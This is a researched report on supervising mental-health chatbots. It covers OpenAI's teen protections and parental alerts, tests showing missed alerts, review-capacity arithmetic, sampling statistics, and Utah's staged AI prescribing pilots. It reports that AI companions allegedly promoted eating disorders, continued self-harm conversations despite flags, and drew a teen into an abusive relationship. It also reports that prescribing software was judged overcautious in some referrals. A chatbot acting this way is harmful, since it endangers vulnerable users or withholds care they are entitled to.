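In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which take longer to work through an answer. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company as saying that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* calls this a "safety router". The router may produce a better reply, but it doesn't alert anyone that the user is in trouble. OpenAI has replaced its models several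 times since then, so the details have probably changed.

OpenAI also retrained the model itself, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the update to GPT-5 cut substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. The paper gives no starting rate, so failures might have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the new version met the company's standards 91% of the time by automatic grading, compared with 77% for the earlier one. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% isn't an everyday failure rate.

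More than 170 clinicians contributed to this work by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers and advising on policy. When they rated the same replies, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Therabot's clinicians watched live conversations, but OpenAI doesn't describe any of its clinicians as doing so. OpenAI also has a council of outside experts, but says it "remains accountable" for the decisions, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT parental controls with help of mental health experts*. The October 2025 update concentrated on psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It did not list eating disorders as a focus, although the company had already said it would recruit experts in them.

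In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the protections apply by default and cover eating disorders, self-harm, violence and other dangers. Users get them if they state an age in that range or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

The software estimates age from signals such as when a person uses ChatGPT and what they talk about. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can appeal and verify their age (Better Internet for Kids, 2026), but teenagers it mistakes for adults have no reason to complain. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test by a branch of the American charity Common Sense Media, used accounts registered to adults. The accounts never switched to the teenage version over many days, even after testers said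 they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, OpenAI responded that it requires further authentication before deciding someone's age, and that it applies some protections in the meantime.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched Health, a part of ChatGPT that connects to a user's health data. The apps it could connect to at launch included MyFitnessPal, which many people use to count calories. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, updated in late October 2026, Health is on by default for eligible teenagers. They choose which data to connect, though some sources may not accept teenagers. A parent who has linked accounts can turn Health off but can't see the data or conversations. Even with Health off, the teenager can still ask ChatGPT about diets.

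A daily record of food and weight could help a chatbot detect dangerously fast weight loss. It could also help the chatbot give a person with anorexia more precise advice on eating less. The help page doesn't mention anyone checking the data for either problem.

### How an alert reaches a parent or friend

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025. Software flags a possible danger, then a small team reads the material and decides whether to contact the parent by email, text message or phone notification. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms because it thinks staying silent would be worse, according to its announcement of the parental controls, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025).

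OpenAI's alerts to parents first covered self-harm. In July 2026, the company added cases in which it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it added disordered eating after the August launch. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review everything the software flags before contacting a parent. They aim to send the alert within an hour of the teenager's message.

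The parent learns the general type of concern but doesn't receive the conversation. According to OpenAI, alerts about disordered eating apply only to ordinary chats, not to Work or Codex, ChatGPT's tools for longer tasks and programming. It is unclear from OpenAI's page whether conversations in Health count as ordinary chats. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent is notified but gets no further alerts.

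In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar feature for adults called Trusted Contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then decides whether to notify the contact, again usually with a target of under an hour.

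Trusted Contact covers only suicide risk, which leaves a gap when a teenager turns 18. Suppose a mother has been receiving alerts about her daughter's purging. Once ChatGPT classifies the daughter as an adult, those alerts stop, though her illness may be just as severe. The daughter can't replace them by naming her mother as a trusted contact.

Both features also depend on people setting them up. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, told Engadget that most parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. OpenAI confirmed that it alerts only parents with linked accounts. It did not say what, if anything, it would do when it flagged dangerous messages about eating from a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's.

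### Testing the alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to find out how much a teenager would have to disclose before a parent heard about it. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four invented teenagers. One, 17-year-old Vivian, had been in residential treatment for an eating disorder. She wanted help restricting food and mentioned fainting and palpitations after sports practice. Another, 16-year-old Elise, described purging up to twice a day and hiding it from her family.

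The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures. None produced an alert.

OpenAI objected that alerts only start working about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. It has since added a warning about this delay to its help page. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for more than three hours and others had not, but it doesn't say how many. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that the institute stood by its findings.

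How much the absence of alerts shows depends on how many accounts were ready to send them. If six had been, getting no alerts would still be consistent with a system that caught up to 39% of such cases. That rate would be poor for disclosures this explicit, but it would not mean that the system never works.

During several weeks of wider testing, the institute received four alerts. Two came before the August launch, from an account on which testers had entered 990 prompts. One arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, a different account produced one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, both within an hour of testing on those subjects. These two were faster than some alerts in November 2025, when Common Sense Media waited between 24 and more than 48 hours, according to Engadget.

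The institute concludes that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single message is. This is possible, but the accounts also differed in other ways. The accounts that produced alerts were paid and had probably been linked for longer than the new ones, which were free. To separate these explanations, testers could link twenty accounts of the same type for a week, use half for homework and half for conversations about distress, and then enter identical disclosures on all twenty.

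Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis line or other professional help. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to offer such help in more than a quarter of those cases. The institute didn't measure how closely its raters agreed. OpenAI says its own data show that ChatGPT displayed more hotlines to under-18s over the same period. Both claims could be true, because a count of hotlines shown doesn't include the cases where ChatGPT should have shown one and didn't.

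Smaller services can respond faster. In the institute's tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, the same kinds of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

### Could people review every user at risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It separately estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that both figures could change substantially as its methods improved.

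The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the actual number was 1.2 billion and the rate had not changed, the calculation would be:

1.2 billion × 0.15% = 1.8 million people a week

1.8 million × 5 minutes = 150,000 hours of reading

150,000 hours ÷ 37.5 hours per reviewer = 4,000 full-time reviewers

With exactly 1 billion users, the estimates would be 1.5 million people and about 3,300 reviewers. Both results are rough, partly because the rate is eleven months older than the user count.

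The calculation also assumes that every flag is correct, though OpenAI acknowledges that some are false alarms. If only one flag in four were correct, the company would need 16,000 reviewers. They would have to cover nights, weekends and dozens of languages, and five minutes would not leave them time to phone anyone.

A large technology company could hire 4,000 reviewers, so the number doesn't rule out human review. But OpenAI describes its review team as small, which makes sense only if the team covers a small share of users. If 1% of the people at risk had linked a parent or trusted contact, that would be 18,000 people a week, and 40 reviewers could read their conversations. The other 99% might get a crisis number and a more careful reply, but no alert would reach anyone who knew them.

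Reviewing conversations about eating disorders would add much more work. OpenAI has published no comparable estimate for eating disorders, but they are probably far more common among its users than suicidal planning. A 2023 analysis, which the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft cited to Engadget, found that 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. If 1% of 1.2 billion users mentioned disordered eating in a week, reading their conversations would take nearly 27,000 reviewers.

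Reviewers therefore need a narrower trigger, such as fainting, repeated purging or a rapid fall in weight. In August, Engadget asked OpenAI which conversations about eating disorders would trigger an alert, and the company referred only to possible "serious self-harm". The October help page is a little broader and refers to behaviours that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern. It gives no examples, so a parent can't tell whether months of skipped lunches would trigger an alert.

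### What the lawsuits allege

Several families have sued over deaths and other harm that they blame on chatbots. The most important allegation for oversight is that a company's software detected the danger and nobody acted.

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom California's Adam's Law is named, sued OpenAI in that state. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while ChatGPT continued the conversations. Fox News similarly describes a teenager whose messages triggered hundreds of flags. It cites former safety researchers as saying that earlier moderation systems reviewed content after it appeared. OpenAI says it now checks content in real time.

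OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that the company also disputes the other families' allegations. According to OpenAI, a court has since coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one California proceeding. This coordination does not decide whether the company was at fault.

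A mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google. She alleged that one of Character.AI's chatbots drew her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide, KPUG reported. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement doesn't establish whether the allegations were true.

If the Raines' account of the flags is correct, better detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI would also have needed a rule for what to do as flags accumulated, and a person with the authority to stop the conversation. But a company may prefer software that records fewer flags, because each one is evidence that it had a warning, just as a clinician may avoid reading chats for fear of blame. Regulators can counter this by asking how many dangerous conversations a company missed, as well as how it handled those it found.

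### When a parent is part of the problem

Alerts to parents make more sense for eating disorders than for many other conditions. Fitzsimmons-Craft supports them because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers relies on the family. Many teenagers with an eating disorder never get treatment, and their parents could first learn of the illness from an alert.

Some parents make things worse, however. They may praise a daughter's weight loss, comment on every meal or be violent. One of the institute's fictional teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father and tells ChatGPT that he would "def kill me" if it contacted him. The institute counts the missing alert as a failure, as it does for the other three teenagers, but an alert to Amara's father might have been more dangerous than none.

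OpenAI protects some of the teenager's privacy by leaving out the transcript, but Amara's father would still learn from the message that she had discussed suicide or self-harm. Each teenager can link to only one parent at a time, and OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page what reviewers do when that parent seems to be the threat. Amara could unlink her account, but OpenAI would then notify her father.

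Trusted Contact handles this better because the user chooses who will hear about a crisis. OpenAI could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school nurse, and allow reviewers to contact that person instead of a parent when a conversation mentions abuse. Reviewers would then have an option besides alerting a dangerous parent or doing nothing. However, a teenager who wants to keep losing weight might choose someone who won't interfere, and reviewers would need training in child protection for each country they cover.

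Calling the police is a riskier alternative. In 2025, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if someone's life was in immediate danger and it couldn't reach a parent. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that the right response also depends on where a teenager lives, because young people in different countries talk about distress differently.

Even an alert to a caring parent may go badly. The alerts the institute received didn't give the time of the conversation, and OpenAI didn't send another when testers kept discussing the same dangers. A frightened parent might search the teenager's room, find nothing and assume the danger had passed. Golin wants companies to test such alerts with a small group first to see whether the teenagers do better afterwards. Nobody seems to have published such a study, though it would be more useful than another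 count of alerts.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

OpenAI's competitors have mostly described limits on what their chatbots discuss and who may use them. These are some of the measures in their policies and announcements from 2025:

| Company | Measure | Eating disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Users must be adults; software detects suicide or self-harm risk and shows a banner with helplines | The usage policy forbids promoting disordered eating, but the banner is for suicide and self-harm |
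| Google (Gemini) | A content policy against dangerous instructions; parents manage access for children under 13 | The policy names them, along with suicide and self-harm |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Trains its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing certain subjects | Covered, along with suicide and self-harm |
| Character.AI | Stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025; shows a helpline when users mention suicide or self-harm | The age limit applies whatever the subject, but the helpline message is for suicide and self-harm |

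None of the measures in the table brings a trained person into a conversation about food. They also depend on the chatbot following the policy. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that Meta's AI companions readily promoted eating disorders to teenagers. Meta announced its new training at about the same time, so the report doesn't show whether the training worked.

A later comparison suggests that the whole industry had paid more attention to suicide. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenage accounts where the companies offered them. The testers found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but they also found "systematic failures" across other conditions, including eating disorders. The Ash study found a similar gap between suicide and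 eating disorders.

The charity's overall ratings are less useful for choosing a chatbot because they cover whole products, including matters such as privacy. A better rating doesn't mean safer answers about food. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Claude as a moderate risk, ChatGPT 5 and the version of Gemini for under-13s as high, and xAI's Grok as unacceptable.

### What outsiders can check

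OpenAI publishes more than most companies. The Cyberbullying Research Center credits it as one of the few major companies to give detailed figures on how many users show signs of crisis. In August 2026, OpenAI began adding tests of replies to under-18s, including on eating disorders, to the system cards that describe its models. Chakarian (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October.

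Tests of replies don't show whether human review works. At the August launch, the Youth AI Safety Institute listed several things that OpenAI had not disclosed, including how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often the system failed to send one. Golin also asked for the number of reviewers and the time they spend on each case. A regulator could request figures like these:

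| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of teenage accounts linked to a parent | How many teenagers the alerts could protect |
| Flags per week and reviewers on duty | Whether staff have time to read properly |
| Time from message to alert, including the slowest 10% | How often the one-hour target fails |
| Share of flags that reviewers dismiss | Whether the software raises too many false alarms or reviewers dismiss too much |
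| Dangerous conversations found in a sample of unflagged ones | How many people the software misses |

An outside researcher can't easily produce the last figure. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a researcher would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find 100 such messages. They would also need permission to see private conversations. A company can search more efficiently by focusing on conversations that its software flags as slightly suspicious, but then outsiders have to trust its choice of sample.

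Test accounts avoid the privacy problem, but they show only what was disclosed and whether an alert followed. When Vivian's disclosures produced no alert, the institute couldn't tell whether the software had missed them, a reviewer had dismissed them or the recent linking had blocked the message, and each of these faults needs a different repair.

Leibowicz and Saltz (2026), in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, argue that a company's own checks cannot replace independent evaluation, and that mental health researchers need access to real systems. Leibowicz works at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies. She and Saltz also complain that AI companies are each working out their own rules for when to pass a conversation to human reviewers. Sharing those rules would let companies learn from each other's mistakes without exchanging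 users' chats.

Auditors are rarely fully independent. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that makers of some products the institute evaluates help to fund it, although the institute says it keeps full editorial control. Torney had also praised OpenAI's parental controls as "a good starting point" in the company's announcement. His organisation's harsh verdict a year later suggests that these ties didn't secure its approval, but a second auditor without such ties would be useful.

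An auditor working under California's new law could learn most by tracing test messages through the whole system. OpenAI could, for example, let the auditor create 100 test accounts without telling the reviewers which accounts these were. The auditor would enter disclosures about suicide, purging and fainting, then use the company's records to see when the software flagged each one, who read it, what they decided and when the alert arrived.

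## Deciding how much supervision is enough

Unlike OpenAI, the eating-disorder charity could in principle hire people to read every conversation. Its 2,000 users hold 10,000 conversations a week. At four minutes each, reading them would take 667 hours, the work of about 18 full-time staff. If each post costs £45,000 a year including tax and pension (an assumed figure), the charity would spend about £800,000 a year on readers and would still need clinicians to answer alerts.

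Few charities have that much money, so they need to know what they would lose by reading less. The charity can work this out in five steps:

1. For each hazard on its list, choose the lightest supervision that could catch it before it causes lasting harm.
2. Calculate how many conversations staff would have to read to detect serious errors at different rates.
3. Decide what rate is acceptable, and compared with what.
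4. Open in stages, and write down beforehand which results will loosen supervision and which will tighten it.
5. Add up the hours. If they cost too much, cut the chatbot's topics, users or opening hours.

### The ladder of supervision

The forms of supervision can be ranked roughly by how much reading they require, from most to least. The hours below are based on assumed times of one minute to approve a reply, four to read a conversation and six to deal with a flag. The charity's monitor is assumed to have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

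| Supervision | Weekly reading at the charity | What it can do for a user in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | About 100,000 replies, 1,667 hours | Stops a bad reply, but the user has to wait |
| Reading everything afterwards | 10,000 conversations, 667 hours | Leads to a correction or a phone call, often the next day |
| Flags plus a random sample | About 542 flags and 300 conversations, 74 hours | Brings help within minutes if the software flags the conversation |
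| Random sample only | 300 conversations, 20 hours | Very little, though it may reveal a fault that would harm others |
| Aggregate statistics only | None, but a few hours of analysis | Nothing |

JEM, the unmonitored body-image chatbot, was near the lowest of these levels of supervision. Totals such as session counts can show that something has changed, but not whether any particular reply was safe. If crisis referrals halve in the week after an update, for example, somebody should find out why.

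A service can use different levels of supervision for different tasks. The charity could approve summaries before users take them to their doctor, review flagged messages and a sample of the rest for help during meals, and review only a sample of the chatbot's explanations of how referrals work.

### What calls for more supervision, and what allows less

When harm could be severe, fast and hard to undo, a person should approve the chatbot's replies before they are sent, or an alert should reach someone within minutes. Reading every conversation the next morning costs about nine times as much as reading only flagged conversations and a sample of the rest, and it is too late for an emergency. It can be the better choice for harm that develops slowly, such as when a user's rules about food become stricter over a month.

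Reading more transcripts may not help reviewers catch hazards that barely show in the text, such as a question the chatbot failed to ask. The charity needs specialist reviewers to find these faults. To learn about symptoms that users never mention, it needs to ask them health questions or phone them.

Users with no other care need closer supervision, because if the charity misses a danger, probably nobody else will notice it.

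Staff also need to read more conversations when a model is new or has changed, because its record is short. Nicholas Jacobson argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report that the level of oversight should depend on the evidence that a system is safe and effective. By that principle, a service can reduce supervision after staff have read many conversations with the same version and found few faults. A service also needs less supervision if its topics are narrow, its replies are written in advance or its mistakes can be corrected in a later message.

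High satisfaction scores do not justify less supervision, because users may like a chatbot that agrees with beliefs caused by their illness. A shortage of money is a good reason to offer a smaller service, but not to supervise it less.

### What a clean sample proves

Professional guidance rarely includes numbers. For example, the checklist in *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools* covers scope, crisis plans and ongoing audits, but not how many conversations to audit, a number that basic statistics can supply.

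Suppose that a chatbot makes a serious error in a share *p* of its conversations, and staff read *n* conversations chosen at random. The chance that they see no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × *p* ≈ 3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If staff find no serious errors in *n* randomly chosen conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

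| Clean random sample | Reading time | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors a week it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 hours | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 20 hours | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 67 hours | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 200 hours | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 2,000 hours | 0.01% | 1 |

Even if staff read 300 conversations and find nothing wrong, the chatbot could still be making as many as 100 serious errors a week. A manager who hears the result may mistake it for proof that the chatbot is safe.

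Small samples also often miss rare errors. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 1,000, the charity's chatbot makes ten a week. Each has a 3% chance of being in a sample of 300, so the sample has only a 26% chance of containing at least one. Three samples in a row would contain none about 40% of the time.

Staff can spread the reading over several weeks. Ten clean weekly samples of 300 are equivalent to one clean sample of 3,000, provided that the chatbot and its users stay much the same. But for most of those ten weeks the charity would not know whether it had a serious problem.

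The number of conversations the charity needs to review depends on the rate of serious errors it wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the size of the service. A company with a million conversations a week would also need 3,000 without a serious error to show that its rate was below 1 in 1,000. But that rate would allow 1,000 serious errors a week, so the company should aim for a much lower one, and it can more easily pay for the review this requires.

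Each error staff find raises the limit. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two. If staff find one serious error in 3,000 conversations, there could be up to 16 a week at the charity, or up to 21 if they find two.

### Why the charity needs both random and targeted samples

Suppose that seven of the ten weekly errors occur in the 500 conversations that look most worrying, such as those that are very long, nearly triggered a flag, or involve a user who recently reported fainting. The other three are scattered among the remaining 9,500. Staff who read 300 of the worrying conversations would find about four errors. If they read 300 chosen at random from the whole week, they would usually find none.

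Targeted reading finds more errors for the charity to fix, but it can't show how common errors are. Extrapolating from four errors in 300 targeted conversations would give more than 130 a week, when the real number is ten. A targeted sample with no errors can also make them seem rarer than they are, because they may be somewhere nobody thought to look. If the chatbot gives bad advice on vegetarian diets, a sample of long and distressed conversations may never reveal it. Random reading could, and the charity could then target that subject.

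A computer should choose the random sample from all hours and all kinds of conversation, and reviewers shouldn't replace a dull conversation with a more interesting one.

The charity also needs to sample users and read each one's conversations together, since gradual harm doesn't show in one conversation. Reading a month of conversations for 15 random users takes about 20 hours. At 15 users a week, staff would cover 300 users in 20 weeks. If they found no case in which the chatbot had helped a user make stricter food rules, then probably fewer than about 1% of users, or 20 people, would have this problem in any one month.

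### What reviewer error does to the numbers

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error they read. If they catch only some, the limit becomes:

Highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ (conversations read × share of errors caught)

If reviewers catch 80% of serious errors and find none in 3,000 conversations, the upper limit is between 12 and 13 serious errors a week instead of ten. If they catch half, the limit is 20. To lower the limit to ten, the charity would have to read 3,750 conversations in the first case and 6,000 in the second, again without finding a serious error.

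The charity's planted errors give only a rough estimate of that share. With a score of 16 out of 20, the true share could still be 58%, which would put the limit at 17 a week. If nobody on the team can recognise a certain fault, reviewing conversations without finding it is not evidence that the chatbot avoids it, however many they review.

Reviewers can also see serious errors that aren't there. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious error, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three. If reviewers also wrongly flag one safe conversation in 500, they will flag about six safe conversations in the same sample. A second specialist should therefore confirm each serious error before the charity counts it.

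### Which error rate is acceptable?

For the charity, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten serious errors a week, or 520 a year. If one in 50 of those errors led to lasting harm, about ten people a year would suffer it. The trustees should see these numbers before they approve the rate, because 1 in 1,000 sounds low and could be advertised as "99.9% safe". They also need something to compare the rate with, and there are three obvious candidates.

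A charity cannot prove that its chatbot makes no serious errors, however many replies it reads. People with eating disorders come to the charity for safety, which is a reason to demand perfection, but a charity that did so would have to close its human services too. Hank Greely compares the demand to expecting driverless cars to be perfect when human drivers "are often terrible". Zero is still a sensible limit for faults that software can block, such as a calorie figure in a reply.

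The charity could require the chatbot to do at least as well as trained helpline staff answering the same questions. This standard is fairer, but the charity may not find a published error rate for eating-disorder helplines. It could measure one by giving the same 300 messages to its helpline staff and the chatbot, then having specialists grade the replies without knowing who wrote them. The test would not measure some of what people do well on the phone, such as noticing a hesitation and asking about it.

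Another objection is that ordinary human practice may be a low standard. This issue arose in a Utah pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided to encourage but not require the software to use a patient's full medical record, partly because humans often renew prescriptions without it. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with limited review, and most states let pharmacists issue some emergency refills from the dispensing history.

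The memorandum also acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a pharmacist may remember them. The missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's renewals are for. A charity that compares its chatbot with a helpline should likewise choose a good helpline and consider what a human can notice that the chatbot can't.

Many of the charity's users are waiting for treatment, and a flawed chatbot may be better for them than no help at all. Utah's office similarly argues that a safety analysis must count the harm of poor access to care. It cites estimates that about 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider, and that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year.

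Almost any service could pass this test, and the benefits are easy to exaggerate. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes only about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Thirty per cent of 125,000 deaths is 37,500, and automatic renewals could prevent only some of those. An eating-disorder chatbot could even do harm by making someone feel supported enough to put off treatment.

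A charity that can afford six staff to supervise a chatbot could employ them on a helpline instead, so "no help" is also the wrong alternative to compare the chatbot with. Together, the six would work 225 hours a week, enough for up to 450 half-hour conversations. The chatbot offers about 22 times as many, but 450 conversations with trained people might do more good.

The helpline is therefore the best main standard. The charity should require the chatbot to do no worse than the helpline in the blind comparison, and set a firm limit on serious errors in case both do badly. If the chatbot fails, the lack of other help is a reason to keep working on it, but not to release it.

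### Releasing in stages: Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot began in January 2026. The state agreed not to enforce certain rules for 12 months so that Doctronic's software could renew prescriptions. The software covers about 190 common drugs, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies and other medicines. It recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

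The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of supervision. In October, Utah began a similar pilot with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes creams and gels for acne. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describe the stages of the Nolla pilot.

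| Supervision | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve every prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two doctors |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |
| Test for moving on | Named measures, such as agreement with doctors, but no pass marks in the review plan | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" |

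Press reports give a different figure for Doctronic. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total, as does the health law professor Michelle Mello in Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The drug list has at least eight classes, so under the press version doctors would check at least 2,000 prescriptions.

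The press version would also be the better design. With about 190 drugs and 250 patients, doctors would see little more than one patient per drug, and might never see a difficult case involving a blood thinner. If they found no serious errors, they could conclude from the rule of three only that the overall rate of such errors was below 1.2%. If they still found none after all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, the limit would be 0.24%. The charity should likewise count conversations separately for its riskiest topics.

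A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the final sample. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample would contain 50, and finding no errors in them could still mean an error rate of up to 6%. A small service has to review a larger share of its cases than a big one to measure its error rate as precisely.

#### What the pilot has found

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when the software recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted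 the renewal in 97% of cases.

Commentators could quote either figure. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the 97% and called the review "very reasonable". But a second opinion that doctors seek only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If Utah had held Doctronic to the 95% pass mark it later set for Nolla, Doctronic would have passed by one figure and failed by the other. A threshold set in advance therefore needs an exact definition of agreement as well as a number.

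Doctors judged that the software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, or about 9% of all requests. The state welcomed this caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more requests. That might help patients, but it would change the system the doctors had been testing.

These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the doctors reviewing the renewals worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The reviewing doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they might not know about a symptom it had failed to ask about. The American College of Physicians objected to letting AI approve renewals alone because a refill request may be when a doctor discovers that a patient is getting worse.

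About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The worst disagreements between the software and the doctors carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

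After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the pilot can't yet show what happens when supervision loosens. The plan for the next stage is also unclear, because Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check 10% of cases, while the agreement requires them to review every case.

#### Loosening and tightening

Utah does not let Doctronic decide for itself when to loosen supervision. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the company must show consistent safety before each new stage, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. The letter answered 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board, who had asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

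The state did tighten the rules for particular drugs. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and similar drugs. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill, with any worrying answer sent to a doctor. HealthDay reports that the state dropped two drugs from the list. The charity could similarly respond to a fault by withdrawing one topic and keeping the rest of the chatbot open.

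Nolla's rule against missed hard stops is a good one because a high agreement rate can hide a few dangerous mistakes. A hard stop means the patient isn't eligible for the drug and must see a doctor. But meeting the rule is weak evidence of safety unless enough of these patients turn up. If only ten of the first 100 patients needed a hard stop and the app caught them all, it could still miss up to about 26% of such patients in the long run. The charity should test its chatbot by entering invented disclosures and counting how many reach the duty clinician, rather than wait for real emergencies.

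Nolla must also report harmful events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. A charity needs a similar deadline for reporting such events to its trustees, because a serious event may require tighter supervision before the next scheduled review.

Prescription renewal is a much simpler task than supporting someone through a meal, so the charity can't use Utah's agreement rates to judge its own chatbot, though it can still use the staged approach.

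### The charity's completed decision

The charity decides to open from noon to 9 p.m. every day, with a clinician on duty until 10 p.m. The fixed wording and alerts for emergencies apply at every stage, and a clinician approves any summary that a user will take to their doctor. For everything else, the charity adopts this plan:

| Stage | Supervision | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
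| 50 users, at least 15 weeks | Staff read all 250 weekly conversations the same day (17 hours) | No confirmed serious error in 3,750 conversations; reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors; alerts work for all 100 explicit test disclosures and at least 90 of 100 indirect ones |
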